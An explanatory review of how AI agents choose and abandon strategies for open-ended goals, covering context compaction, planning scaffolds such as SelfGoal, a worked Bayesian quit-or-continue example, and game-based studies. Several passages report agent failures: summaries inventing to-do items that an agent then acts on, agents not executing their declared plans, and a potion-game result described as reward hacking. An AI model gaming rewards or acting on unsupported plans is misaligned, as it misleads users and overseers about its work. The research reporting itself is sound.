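# How AI agents choose strategies for open-ended goals and decide when to abandon them

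## What an open-ended goal asks an agent to decide

An AI agent is a program in which a language model pursues a goal by taking actions, such as searching the web, writing files or sending messages, and responding to the results. Many agent tasks are verifiable, meaning that a program or an answer key can score the result automatically. For example, repaired code either passes its tests or fails them. An open-ended goal, such as raising money for a charity, running a shop or answering a research question, has no answer or end state fixed in advance, so the agent must decide what counts as doing well or how far to go.

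An agent with an open-ended goal has to choose a strategy, meaning its general approach rather than the individual steps that carry it out. It also has to decide, usually on limited evidence, whether to continue with a strategy that has produced little so far. People face the same two choices, and planners, economists and psychologists developed much of the vocabulary for them before language models existed.

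### Model, scaffold and context

A language model takes in text and produces text. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) notes that the model by itself retains nothing between calls. The rest of an agent is its scaffold, the software that gives the model tools, memory, instructions and a loop in which to act. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) uses "harness" for much the same thing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review, lists memory, a computer interface and web browsers among the tools. It also observes that users often state the goal in ordinary language. Anthropic's guide *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents more briefly as "LLMs [large language models] autonomously using tools in a loop".

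In each pass through the loop, the model reads its instructions and the record of what has happened so far, then writes an action, such as a search query. The scaffold carries out the action and adds the result to the record, which the model reads before writing its next action. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* defines an agent's configuration at any moment as the model's parameters plus the scaffold, which consists of prompts, memory, tools and control logic. Both the model and the scaffold affect behaviour, so a finding about how an agent chooses strategies applies to the combination and not to the model alone. For example, an agent that gives up too soon under one set of instructions may persist under another.

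The text that the model reads at each step is its context. Context has a maximum length, and models use it less well as it fills up, which engineers call context rot. *Slipstream* (2026) cites accuracy losses of 13.9 to 85 per cent in long contexts, even when all the relevant information is still present. Developers therefore have the agent pause some way before the limit, while a model writes a summary to replace the record, and then resume work. According to *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (2026), this procedure, called compaction, shortens the text by 90 to 99 per cent, and the model may keep different information on another run. Some agents also write notes to a file outside the context and read them back later.

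An agent that reviews its strategy after many hours of work may therefore have little more than a page of summary to go on. *CompAct-Bench* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how well an agent can continue from such a summary. It used 200 tasks in web research, software engineering and office work, all of which the same agent had solved in three out of three attempts. A quarter, half or three quarters of the way through a task, one of twelve models cut the history to about a tenth of its length. The agent then carried on from the summary, with only as many further actions as the original run had needed. It finished 56.7 per cent of the tasks on average, and 68.5 per cent with the best summariser, Claude Opus 5. Some of that loss may come from the tight limit on actions, or from tasks that would have failed on a fourth attempt anyway. When a summary left out something critical, the agent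 more often repeated work it had already done. Summaries presented a tentative finding as settled in 56.7 per cent of the runs that ended early, compared with 46.0 per cent of those that ran out of actions.

The damage also depended on where progress was stored. In coding tasks, where earlier work survives in the files, success rose from 64.0 per cent when the summary came early to 86.1 per cent when it came late. Success in web research fell from 52.9 to 34.6 per cent over the same comparison, because the evidence exists only in the record. An agent's knowledge of which donors it has approached, and why an approach failed, is closer to the web research case unless the agent keeps notes.

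Summaries can add material as well as lose it. In *Prune the Summary, Not the History*, Min and Chen (2026) found that up to 67.7 per cent of the open to-do entries in summaries from OpenClaw, a widely used agent system, had no source in the environment's output or the previous summary. The summarising model had written these plans itself, and the agent could not distinguish them from facts. In one task, a user wanted to send a friend some film titles "as per their request". The summary turned this into an instruction to send the list, and the agent sent every title in the note, including ones the friend had not asked for. Min and Chen traced 35 failed runs and found that 29 failed on an action that carried out a particular summary entry. Only four of those 29 entries had support. Deleting unsupported entries raised the share of tasks solved in all three runs by between 2.1 and 8.9 per cent.

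Both experiments used verifiable tasks, so the errors were discovered when the agent failed the check. An agent with an open-ended goal has no such check, so if it judges a strategy too early, that judgment could stay in its record for the rest of the job.

### Three kinds of open-ended goal

Some goals, most typically profit, are to increase a number that has no upper limit. Everyone can read the number, but no value counts as finished, so the agent has to decide how much risk to take, what period to measure over, and when more effort is no longer worthwhile. It also has to decide what it won't do to increase the number, since the goal itself doesn't rule out any methods.

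For other goals, people disagree about how to measure success. When the goal is good research, for example, competent judges weigh novelty, soundness and usefulness differently, so they may disagree about the same paper. The agent usually falls back on a proxy, something countable that stands in for the desired result, such as the number of experiments completed. A proxy makes progress visible, but it can rise even when the result it stands for doesn't improve.

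Some agents pick their own goals. In *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025) built one from Qwen3-4B, a small language model. At the start of each run, the agent proposed a task or modified one from the user. It worked with tools for reading, writing and listing files, and saved a summary in a file it could read in later runs. Without a task from the user, it chose to write a calculator, a password generator, a leap-year checker, a palindrome checker and several programs for recognising perfect and square numbers, all common exercises in the text that such models learn from. It sometimes failed to record that it had finished a task and so proposed the same one again. Its choices were most varied when it stored the task, the action and the outcome together.

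The same agent carried out long, detailed instructions reliably. It failed on deliberately vague requests, sometimes because it gave up too early and sometimes because it explored too little of its surroundings. These are qualitative observations of one small model from 2025, so they are little evidence of what larger models do now, but they do show that an agent can be good at carrying out a task but bad at choosing one. Nachkov and colleagues also argue that no agent's goals are wholly its own, because the system prompt always constrains them, even when it is as loose as "maximize your long-term creative impact in the environment".

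Real assignments often mix these kinds of goal. An agent told to raise as much money as it can for a charity of its choice has no upper limit on the amount, and it must also choose the charity, which the aim of raising the most money doesn't determine.

### Ill-structured and wicked problems

Two papers from 1973 described goals like these before any machine could attempt them. *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems* (Simon, 1973) lists six marks of a well-structured problem. The first is a definite test for any proposed solution, with a mechanical way to apply it. The next three are that the solver can represent the starting point, the goal and everything between; the possible moves; and whatever it may learn on the way. Fifth, if the problem involves acting on the world, the representation must correctly predict what the actions will do. Sixth, all of this must take only a practicable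 amount of computing and search. An ill-structured problem lacks some or all of these marks.

Simon's main example is an architect designing a house for a client who supplies a family size and a budget. The architect can't tell from these when a design is right, and no list could cover every structure and material that might be considered. The architect can still start work, because thinking about the house means recalling further requirements, and these divide the job into parts such as the floor plan or the heating. Each part, while the architect is working on it, is a fairly ordinary, well-structured problem with its own tests, although the design as a whole is ill structured.

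The solver works this way because its working memory is limited. Simon assumed that it handles a few items at a time and draws on a very large store of knowledge, so most of what it knows is out of view at any moment. He recognized that a designer working on the roof may undo an earlier decision about the walls, having forgotten the reasons for it, and that the finished house may then violate requirements it met at an earlier stage. The order of work also affects the result, so an architect who starts with the facade will design a different house from one who starts with the rooms. A language-model agent with a short context and extensive training fits Simon's description of the solver fairly closely.

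Acting on the world brings in new information, which Simon treated in the same way as information recalled from memory. A robot compares what happened with what it expected, revises its picture of the problem, and continues from there. A chess program does something similar after each reply from its opponent, and because moves on a real board cannot be taken back, playing a whole game means redefining the problem repeatedly. Simon concluded that ill-structured problems need no fundamentally new mechanism, and that the boundary between well-structured and ill-structured problems is vague and depends on the solver's abilities. The psychologist Stephen Reed revisited the claim after four decades of further research and supported it, but added that the same principles apply differently as problems become less structured.

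Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber, who taught planning and design at Berkeley, were less hopeful. In *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* (1973) they called the problems of social policy "wicked", in contrast to the "tame" problems of chess or mathematics. A wicked problem has no definitive formulation, because how people describe it depends on what they think would solve it. A planner who takes poverty to be a lack of income will look for different remedies from one who blames poor schooling. A wicked problem also has no stopping rule, so planners stop when they run out of time, money or patience, not because they have solved it. Solutions can be judged better or worse but not true or false, and different parties judge them by different values. No test can show immediately or conclusively how well a solution worked, because its consequences continue over time. Trying a solution also has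 lasting effects, since a city cannot build a motorway to see whether it works and then restore the neighbourhood.

Simon attributes the difficulty mostly to limits on the solver's knowledge and computing power, so a stronger solver will find more problems tractable. Rittel and Webber attribute some of it to disagreement among people over what they want, which greater power does not remove. Profit fits Simon's account better because people agree on how to measure it. Goals with a disputed measure are nearer to wicked problems, and an agent that picks a measure for them has taken a side, whether or not its user notices. Rittel and Webber's point that attempts leave traces applies to almost any agent with an email account, since it cannot unsend five hundred appeals the way it can rerun a program.

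### The decisions in order

Take an invented agent whose user has asked it to raise money for a charity, with a week to do it. Its decisions, in the order in which they depend on one another, are these:

1. Interpret the goal. The user may want money by Friday, or may care more about finding supporters who will give again next year.
2. Choose a measure. Dollars received is the obvious one. Replies or page visits arrive sooner, but they are proxy measures.
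3. List strategies: writing to past donors, a sponsored event, an application to a foundation.
4. Check each against time, money, skills and permissions. A foundation that takes three months to reply is no use this week, and the agent may have no authority to spend money or to write in the charity's name.
5. Try one.
6. Read the result, which includes asking whether the trial was long enough and well enough executed to show anything.
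7. Continue, revise locally, or pivot.

These steps are in logical order, but an agent can return to earlier ones while working on later ones, as the architect does in Simon's account. For example, an agent that finds many page visits but no donations has reason to reconsider both its strategy and its measure of progress.

The last decision is between a local revision and a pivot. A local revision changes how the agent carries out a strategy but keeps the strategy, as when it writes a new subject line or sends the emails at a different hour. A pivot replaces the strategy but keeps the goal, as when the agent stops writing to donors and organises a sponsored run. The boundary depends on how broadly one describes the strategy, so anyone who counts pivots has to fix the description first. Moving from private donors to companies is a revision if the strategy is "outreach by email", but a pivot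 if it is "appeals to past supporters".

An agent has to divide its time between exploration, which means trying options to learn about them, and exploitation, which means using the option that looks best so far. An agent that only exploits can settle on a mediocre strategy because it happened to try that one first. If it only explores, it learns a great deal but never uses what it learns to pursue the goal.

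### When to continue and when to quit

Decision theory offers a rule for the last step. An agent should continue with a strategy only if the expected value of continuing, including the value of what it will learn, exceeds the expected value of the best alternative minus the resources needed to switch to it. The rule includes only future gains and losses, so it excludes sunk costs, which are time or money already spent that cannot be recovered. Past effort matters only for what it has shown about the strategy and for anything useful it has produced, such as a finished mailing list. Giving past effort more weight than this leads to escalation of commitment, which is putting more into a failing course of action because of what has already been put into it.

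In an invented example, an agent has 40 hours. Outreach brings in $20 donations at random, averaging 1 an hour if the strategy works and 0.1 an hour if it doesn't, and there is initially a 50% chance that it works. A safe alternative brings in $8 an hour, and switching to it costs nothing. The agent starts with outreach because its initial expected value is higher, at $11 an hour (half of $20 plus half of $2).

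The first hour brings no donation. The probability of an hour without a donation is about 0.37 (e⁻¹) if outreach works and 0.90 (e⁻⁰·¹) if it does not. By Bayes' rule, the chance that outreach works falls from 0.5 to 0.37 ÷ (0.37 + 0.90), or 0.29. Its expected yield is now $7.20 an hour, below the $8 available elsewhere. An agent that compared hourly rates would switch and collect 39 × $8 = $312 in the remaining hours.

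The agent would do better to test outreach for one more hour, which has an expected return of $7.20. There is about a 25 per cent chance that the hour brings at least one donation. If it does, the chance that outreach works rises to 0.73, and its expected yield rises to about $15 an hour, or $575 over the remaining 38 hours. Otherwise, the agent takes the safe option for those 38 hours and earns $304. The expected total is 7.20 + 0.25 × 575 + 0.75 × 304, or about $379. This is $67 more than the agent would earn by taking the safe option immediately, because it can choose after seeing the result of the test.

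The same calculation after each further empty hour gives these figures:

| Empty hours so far | Chance that outreach works | Expected yield per hour | Switch now | Test one more hour, then take the better option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.29 | $7.20 | $312 | $379 |
| 2 | 0.14 | $4.55 | $304 | $322 |
| 3 | 0.06 | $3.13 | $296 | $297 |
| 4 | 0.03 | $2.48 | $288 | $284 |
| 5 | 0.01 | $2.20 | $280 | $275 |

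The calculations cover only the next hour, which slightly understates the value of testing, so the rows for three and four hours are close calls. By the fifth hour, the agent should quit outreach because hardly any result from further testing could change the choice. The chance that outreach works is then about 0.01, and even two donations in the next hour would not raise its expected yield above $8.

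The decision also depends on the time remaining. After two empty hours, another test is worthwhile if 38 hours remain, but not if fewer than about seven do, because the agent would have too little time to use what it learned. A switching cost favours staying only to the extent that staying might avoid it. If setting up the alternative cost $16, an agent that had spent five empty hours would almost certainly have to pay that sooner or later. The cost would therefore lower the expected return from staying and from switching by nearly the same amount, and switching at once would still be better.

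An agent can persist with a strategy too long, or it can drop one on evidence too weak to show that it fails, which is premature abandonment. Staying with outreach to the end after five hours without donations would raise about $77 in expectation, compared with $280 from switching. Leaving after the first hour, however, would be premature. Correcting one error pushes an agent towards the other. An instruction never to give up would do harm at hour five, as would an instruction to move on quickly at hour one. If compaction turns "one hour, no donations" into "outreach does not work", the agent loses the figures it needs to see that it has reason to test again.

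Even a correct decision can turn out badly. The agent that quits after five hours without results abandons outreach that was working about one time in ninety, so we have to judge a decision by what the agent could know at the time.

The example is easy because it supplies the odds, both donation rates and the value of the alternative. A real agent has to estimate all of these, and it may not have thought of the best alternative. Its starting estimate alone can change the answer. Each empty hour multiplies the odds that outreach works by about 0.41, so an agent that began at nine to one in favour would need two or three more empty hours to reach the same level of doubt. An observer could not tell from its behaviour during those hours whether it was ignoring the evidence or had started out more confident.

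## Methods that break a vague goal into plans

An agent can't act directly on an instruction such as "earn more money". It needs smaller goals before it can bid, send an email or write code. A developer can let the model come up with these goals as it works, or build a scaffold that makes the model write them down, choose among them and add more as results come in.

In *SELFGOAL*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025) present a system, SelfGoal, that breaks a goal down while the agent works. They contrast it with two earlier kinds of scaffold. Some break the goal down before the agent acts, so the plan doesn't reflect what the agent later learns. Others let the agent act and then write down lessons, which they say tend to be narrow and hard to rank.

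### How SelfGoal builds its tree

SelfGoal keeps a tree of short texts. The root is the user's goal, and each branch divides a goal into more specific ones. The leaves are the subgoals that the system has not yet divided. A single language model performs every step using different prompts, and its parameters never change.

To start the tree, the scaffold asks the model what subgoals would serve the main goal, offering the analogy of people who look for food and shelter because they want to survive. The agent then repeats three steps:

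1. **Search.** The model reads a description of the current situation and a list of the leaves, considers how each would help, and picks the most useful ones.
2. **Act.** The scaffold copies the chosen subgoals into the prompt as advice, and the model decides on an action.
3. **Decompose.** For each chosen subgoal, the scaffold shows the model the latest action and its result and asks for finer subgoals. It compares each new one with the existing leaves using cosine similarity, a score that approaches 1 as two texts become more alike. It adds the new subgoal only if the score is below a set threshold. When several rounds pass with nothing to add, the tree stops growing.

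SelfGoal uses feedback to add branches to the tree. In a game about contributing to a shared pot, for example, an early subgoal was to contribute "strategically", and a later one was to contribute less if the group's average had been rising. The root stays the same. SelfGoal doesn't record which subgoals led to good results, so whether the agent retries a failed subgoal depends on what the model selects for the current situation.

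### From "earn more money" to a bid

In the auction test, four agents each have $20,000 to spend on 15 items worth between $2,000 and $10,000, which come up one at a time in random order. Yang and colleagues give "earn more money" as an example of guidance too general to help here. The root of their published auction tree is a little more precise, asking for the highest profit of all the bidders. One branch below it runs as follows:

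- allocate the budget efficiently
- prioritise items whose estimated value is well above the starting price
- consider the competition
- use the available information
- adjust the bidding strategy
- analyse earlier bidding patterns
- target items with lower competition

An agent can act on two of these. It can compare each item's estimated value with its starting price as the item comes up, and it can save money for the kinds of item its rivals have been ignoring. The others mostly name topics to think about. Deeper entries in a tree aren't always more precise, either. In the tree for the shared-pot game, "Risk Management" appears fourteen levels down, although the label may be the heading of a longer instruction.

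The search step matters because which subgoals are useful depends on the situation. When money is short, for example, looking for bargains is better than bidding on the most expensive item. The agent did worse when Yang and colleagues replaced the model's choice of subgoals with a random one. Middle values of the threshold for adding subgoals worked best, since a shallow tree lacked detail and a very deep one filled up with near-duplicates.

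A bargaining example shows how a subgoal can lead an agent to collect information. Two agents, Alice and Bob, have to divide a book, a hat and two balls, and Alice's goal is to make their profits as equal as possible. Alice values the hat at $6 and each ball at $2, while Bob values the book at $8 and the hat at $2. Alice follows the subgoal "ask clarifying questions" and asks Bob for his valuations. She then proposes to take the hat and one ball, give Bob the book, and leave the other ball unclaimed, so each makes $8.

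Yang and colleagues contrast this with a rival method that split the items evenly without asking, and report profits of $8 for Alice and $10 for Bob. By the example's valuations, however, the even split also gives each of them $8. SelfGoal's advantage here was that Alice knew the deal was equal before proposing it. Leaving a ball unclaimed also cost her $2 and helped nobody, which makes sense only because the researchers had set equality as the goal. Of the decisions listed in the previous section, SelfGoal helps with finding strategies and fitting them to circumstances, but it relies on a measure of success set in advance.

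### SelfGoal's results

The comparison covered four games and four other methods. ReAct has the model reason before each action, and ADAPT divides a task further when the model cannot carry it out. Reflexion has the model reflect on failures, while CLIN keeps a list of learned statements about what contributes to what. Yang and colleagues ran each method with seven models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 Turbo. SelfGoal had the best score in 26 of the 28 combinations of model and game. These are the results with GPT-4 Turbo:

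| Game and measure | ReAct | ADAPT | Reflexion | CLIN | SelfGoal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auction, skill rating (higher is better) | 36.46 | 35.40 | 34.41 | 38.98 | 39.02 |
| Bargaining, profit gap (lower is better) | 1.94 | 1.80 | 1.92 | 1.83 | 1.71 |
| Guessing two-thirds of the average (higher is better) | 92.57 | 91.31 | 94.41 | 90.88 | 94.54 |
| Shared pot, percentage contributed (lower is better) | 19.55 | 16.70 | 22.90 | 31.35 | 11.95 |

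Some of these leads are too small to be meaningful. Ratings in a related auction test had a margin of error of about 3 points, so SelfGoal and CLIN effectively tied in the auction. SelfGoal's lead was clearer with GPT-3.5, where it scored 27.40 against 22.85 for the next best method.

SelfGoal also used far more computation. In a separate auction comparison using GPT-3.5, it processed about 1.7 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per round, compared with 0.3 million for ReAct. When Yang and colleagues limited each subgoal to two branches, SelfGoal used about as many tokens as ADAPT, and its lead over ADAPT shrank from 6.5 points to 2.

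A different problem with the shared-pot game is that its score may not measure what the agent was asked to do. Five players each decide how many tokens to put in a pot, which the game doubles and divides equally. A player gets back only 0.4 of each token it contributes, so a selfish player gives nothing, and the researchers scored low contributions as better. But all five players used the same method, and everyone gains when everyone contributes. On average, players' holdings grow by the percentage they contribute, so the SelfGoal players gained about 12 per cent and the ReAct players about 20 per cent. The stated goal was to maximise one's own tokens, and groups that contributed more did this better even though they scored worse.

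All seven models date from 2023 or early 2024, and a current model may write equally good subgoals without a tree.

### Training a model to try different strategies

SelfGoal changes only what the model reads, whereas *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration* (Szot, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2026) changes the model itself through reinforcement learning. In this kind of training, a model attempts a task several times, a program scores each attempt, and an update makes the better-scoring behaviour more likely. The reward comes only at the end of an attempt, for completing the task. In the coding tasks, for instance, the model's code has to pass a set of tests.

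If all attempts at a hard task fail, they score the same and the model learns nothing from them. Making the model's choices more random does not help much, because it tends to produce small variations on one idea. In one phone task, for example, an agent had to change a new note's file type from .md to .txt, which required opening a dropdown menu. In sixteen ordinary samples, the model mostly tapped slightly different points on the file name.

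In strategy-guided exploration, the model writes a short strategy in words before each action and then acts on it. To vary the strategies, the training system samples their words at a high temperature, a setting that makes unlikely words more common, and samples the actions at a lower one. About a quarter of the time, it also shows the model a strategy that failed earlier on the same task and asks for a different or corrected one. It shows successful strategies too, though less often in most environments. With this method, the model's taps on the phone task spread across the dialogue box, and some reached the menu. Because the model writes a strategy at every step, many are closer to a plan for the next move than to a general approach to the goal.

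Szot and colleagues trained small models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, in four environments and tested them on tasks that they had not seen in training. The figures are the percentages solved in a single attempt:

| Environment | Before training | Standard training | Strategy-guided exploration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard coding problems | 13.5 | 22.0 | 29.2 |
| Phone apps | 16.7 | 21.9 | 36.7 |
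| Household tasks in simulation | 42.6 | 46.0 | 60.8 |
| Using tools across apps | 47.8 | 49.3 | 66.6 |

The models given standard training also wrote a strategy before acting, so the gain came from mixing temperatures and reflecting on earlier strategies. Some evidence also suggests that the model learned to solve problems it couldn't solve before. On the coding problems used for training, the original model solved 69 per cent at least once in 2,048 attempts, while the trained model solved 73 per cent on a single attempt. The method barely helped a model with 600 million parameters, which was probably too weak to produce useful alternatives.

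All of these tasks were verifiable, which the method requires because both the training update and the reflection step need a reward. The reflection step uses it to identify which strategies failed. Without a reward, a model could still write varied strategies, but variety alone may make its performance worse. Before any training, mixed temperatures raised the share of coding problems that the model solved at least once in 16 attempts, but lowered the share it solved on a single attempt. The extra variety helps only if something can identify the attempt that worked.

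A developer could substitute a proxy measure, such as dollars raised. But each update in these experiments used between 128 and 1,024 attempts, and no charity could give an agent that many trials with real donors. Simulated donors or a model acting as judge could supply enough scores, although the agent would then learn what earns high scores from the simulation or the judge. A developer could also train the agent on verifiable tasks and hope that the habit of trying different strategies carries over to open-ended goals. Szot and colleagues did not test any of these options.

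### Whether agents follow the plans they declare

Both methods assume that a plan in the prompt guides what the agent does. Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, tested this assumption with three models on household, web and software tasks. The model chose one of four planning modes, which are ways of organising the work, and then wrote a plan for the task:

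- **Predefined:** write the whole plan first and follow it without changes.
- **Sequential:** carry out one step, look at the result, and revise the remaining steps if necessary.
- **Hierarchical:** divide the task into subgoals and hand each one to a separate worker.
- **Search:** write several rival plans, try each from a fresh start, and have a judge pick the best attempt.

In one condition, the scaffold put the plan in the prompt and let the agent decide what to do at each step. In another, it passed the plan to a program written for that mode, which controlled the order of work.

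A rule-based checker compared the agent's log with its plan to detect mismatches. It removed text from the plan that did not describe an action, then looked in the log for an action matching each remaining step. An agent passed only if it carried out every step the checker could score, in the planned order, though it could take other actions in between. For example, one agent planned to go to the countertop, take a mug, clean it at the sink and put it in the coffee machine. It visited two countertops before finding the mug, and the checker allowed the extra visit.

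When the plan was only in the prompt, agents followed it in 12 to 45 per cent of runs on three of the four benchmarks, depending on the model and benchmark. On the fourth, a set of web tasks called WebArena, they followed it in 42 to 68 per cent. Agents followed long plans least often. In the household tasks, they followed 37 to 50 per cent of plans with four or five steps, but only 5 to 21 per cent of those with six or seven. Some drop is expected, because a checker that requires every step will fail longer plans more often. But if each step had an 85 per cent chance of being done in order, the pass rate would fall only from 44 per cent for five-step plans to 32 per cent for seven-step plans, a smaller drop than the one observed.

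These percentages are rough because people also find it hard to judge whether an agent followed its plan. Two annotators who read 100 household runs agreed on 71 of them, and the checker agreed with each annotator about as well as they agreed with each other. The checker also counts sensible changes of plan as mismatches, so an agent that drops a step after learning it is unnecessary fails in the same way as one that forgets it. Research agents can also drift from their instructions during long runs, as a later section describes.

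### A bad plan or bad execution

When an agent fails, it may have chosen a poor plan, or it may have had a good plan and not carried it out. To tell these apart, Oota and colleagues ran every mode on every task under the program written for it, whatever the model would have chosen. If a mode works when a program enforces it but not when it is only in the prompt, the problem is execution. If the program follows the chosen mode and fails where another mode succeeds, the problem is the choice. These are the success rates, in per cent, for one of the models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash:

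| Benchmark | No plan | Plan in the prompt | Model's chosen mode, enforced | Best single mode, enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household) | 44.0 | 48.0 | 72.1 | 91.8 (search) |
| WebArena (web) | 45.5 | 47.2 | 46.0 | 58.0 (search) |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 38.4 | 36.0 | 41.5 | 44.2 (hierarchical) |
| Mind2Web (web) | 5.8 | 3.8 | 5.1 | 5.7 (search) |

Putting a plan in the prompt made little difference, and on two benchmarks the agent did slightly worse with one. Oota and colleagues attribute the largest gains to execution, citing the rise from 48 to 92 per cent on household tasks. But those two results differ in mode as well as execution. With the plan in the prompt, the model chose the sequential mode for at least 107 of the 134 household tasks, and when that mode was enforced, the agent solved 63 per cent. So roughly 15 points of the gain came from execution and the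 other 29 from using a different mode.

Search also benefited from making about three attempts per task, each from a fresh start, which a real agent may not be able to do. Three ordinary attempts with the same judge solved only 53 per cent of household tasks, so retries explain only a small part of search's lead. The hierarchical mode, which needs no fresh starts, solved 84 per cent.

The models were poor at choosing a mode. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, letting the model choose did worse than using the best single mode for every task. Oota and colleagues randomly shuffled each model's choices across tasks and found no reliable evidence that the real choices did better than the shuffled ones. The models preferred some modes overall but did not fit the mode to the task. Showing them examples of tasks with suitable modes raised DeepSeek's success on household tasks from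 66 to 81 per cent when it reasoned before choosing, but the gains on other benchmarks were 5 points or less.

The text of a plan was also a poor guide to whether it would work. Another model graded the plans for the household tasks from 0 to 3, and its grades had almost no relation to success. In the prompt-only condition, DeepSeek's plans averaged 2.84, but the agent solved only 48 per cent of the tasks. With search, its plans averaged 2.53 and it solved about 91 per cent. Nor did the agent have to complete a plan to succeed. On the software tasks, DeepSeek's hierarchical plans had nearly 14 parts on average and the agent completed only about two of them, yet hierarchical planning was its most successful mode.

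An agent with an open-ended goal can't repeat the whole procedure without an automatic test of success, but it can still compare its log with its plan. Suppose a fundraising agent plans to write to past donors and send a reminder two days later, and no money arrives. If the log shows that it never sent the reminders, the lack of donations is weak evidence against the strategy, and the agent should carry out the plan before it considers changing strategy.

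## Laboratory tests of how models choose goals and explore

In most of the experiments so far, someone else chose the goal and the agent only had to find a way to reach it. An agent with an open-ended goal also has to decide what to aim for next, and whether to look for new options or use the ones it has. Researchers have studied these choices in small games, where they can record every move and compare the agent's moves with those of people or simple programs.

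### A game with six potions

In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) compared five models with 175 people in a potion-brewing game. Each of the six potions has one fixed recipe of two or four ingredients in a particular order. The player sees how many ingredients a potion needs and which four are available, but not the order. For some potions these ingredients are mushrooms, a butterfly, a horseshoe and a frog, and for others they are finished potions. In each round the player chooses a potion, picks the ingredients one at a time, and sees whether the flask fills or stays empty.

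A two-ingredient potion has 12 possible ordered pairs of ingredients, so a player who tries them in turn needs at most 12 rounds. A four-ingredient potion uses all four ingredients in one of 24 possible orders. Some recipes share parts, so solving one can help with another. Once a flask fills, the player chooses between brewing that potion again, which is certain to work, and starting on a different one.

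The game begins with 12 practice rounds in which the player makes assigned potions, followed by 144 rounds of free choice. The player then takes a test that requires making each of the six potions four times, along with two new ones whose recipes follow from the others. Nobody told the players about the test beforehand or rewarded them for learning recipes.

The models played a text version 50 times each, with a record of all earlier rounds in the prompt. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning. Centaur is a model that its developers trained to imitate people in psychology experiments. These are the average results, with the test scores covering only the six familiar potions:

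| | People | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Qwen3 32B | Centaur |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flasks filled in free rounds (%) | 40 | 70 | 87 | 7 | 68 | 26 |
| Correct in the test (%) | 64 | 99 | 22 | 16 | 19 | 17 |
| Chose the same potion as in the round before (%) | 54 | 53 | 93 | 93 | 94 | 35 |
| Chose a two-ingredient potion (%) | 61 | 62 | 93 | 62 | 88 | 63 |
| Variety of choices (0 = always one potion, 1.79 = all six equally) | 1.67 | 1.51 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 1.41 |

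People usually worked out one recipe after another and then rehearsed them in rotation. GPT-5 typically found one easy recipe, which varied from run to run, and brewed it for the rest of the game. Its median test score was 17 per cent, or one potion in six. Gemini, unlike the other models, learned nearly every recipe.

Claude also stayed with one potion, usually the first on the list, but in most runs it never filled a flask in the free rounds. There were at most 24 possible orders and 144 rounds, so it must have repeated orders that had already failed, even though its prompt included those failures. People worked through the possible orders systematically about 13 times per game on average, while no model averaged more than four. Wording may explain part of Claude's failure, because its success rate rose to 45 per cent when Molinaro and colleagues replaced the potions with acrobatic moves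 and kept the rules the same.

Molinaro and colleagues describe GPT-5's behaviour as reward hacking, meaning that it exploited a known solution to collect positive feedback. That seems harsh, because the prompt described how to make potions and never asked the player to learn all six. A player who only wanted full flasks would do better playing like GPT-5 than like a person. GPT-5's approach becomes a disadvantage when the player is asked for a different potion, as happened in the test. The results are therefore better evidence of what models do by default than of how well they pursue a stated goal.

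Asking the models to reason step by step mostly strengthened their existing habits. GPT-5 filled 99 per cent of its flasks and repeated its previous choice 98 per cent of the time. Gemini, which already varied its choices, repeated itself less often and scored 100 per cent in the test. Only Qwen3 moved away from its earlier habit. Its repeats fell from 94 to 69 per cent and its test score doubled to 38 per cent. Telling models to act as university students taking part in a study made little difference.

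All five models date from 2025 or earlier. Molinaro and colleagues also had GPT-5.4, a model from 2026, play on a website like the one people had used. It chose the same potion as in the previous round 84 per cent of the time but filled only 27 per cent of its flasks, often repeating orders whether or not they had worked. Difficulty operating the website may explain some of this.

People may have kept switching because they could see progress before they had any success. Molinaro, Colas and colleagues proposed this explanation in *Latent Learning Progress Drives Autonomous Goal Selection in Human Reinforcement Learning*, when they first ran the game with people. A player who has ruled out ten of the twelve pairs has an empty flask but is close to the answer. An agent that judges a strategy only by its successes would miss this progress and might drop the strategy just before it worked.

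### When to give up a half-filled net

In a second game, Molinaro and colleagues tested when players abandon a goal. Over 300 rounds, the player fills fishing nets and scores a point for each full one. A net holds a set amount, such as 33 units, of a single kind of animal. Each round offers different amounts of crab, octopus and fish, and these amounts drift from round to round and occasionally jump. Taking the kind already in the net adds to it, but taking another kind empties the net first.

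Suppose the net holds 20 units of crab, and the offers have settled at 2 crab or 6 fish a round. Filling the net with crab would take seven more rounds, but starting again with fish would take six. The player should switch to fish and treat the 20 crab as a sunk cost.

Molinaro and colleagues estimated how much abandoning the net had to be worth before a player was as likely to switch as to stay. An ideal player would have a switching point of 0. A higher figure means holding on too long, and a negative one means premature abandonment. Each model played 40 times:

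| | People | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 | Qwen3 32B | Centaur |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switching point | 3.17 | 2.49 | 4.55 | 2.67 | −1.68 |
| Nets filled | 38.6 | 39.0 | 36.7 | 34.1 | 20.1 |
| Took the best alternative when switching (%) | 95 | 97 | 94 | 90 | 82 |

Claude is missing from the table because it hardly ever switched animals. It did so in only 10 of its 40 games, and only once in each of those.

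People and every model except Centaur stuck with a strategy too long. Centaur switched too early and filled about half as many nets, but it also chose poor replacements, so switching early may not explain the whole shortfall. Qwen3 held on about as long as people did but filled fewer nets, possibly because it chose worse replacements. Gemini's resemblance to people is harder to interpret because it may have seen the human data, which were public, in training.

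### Counting exploration and exploitation errors

It's hard to say when repeating a potion is a mistake, because that depends on what the player wants. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) avoided this difficulty in *Exploration and Exploitation Errors Are Measurable for Language Model Agents* by counting as errors only the moves that no reasonable strategy would produce. Their measure uses only the agent's actions, not its reasoning.

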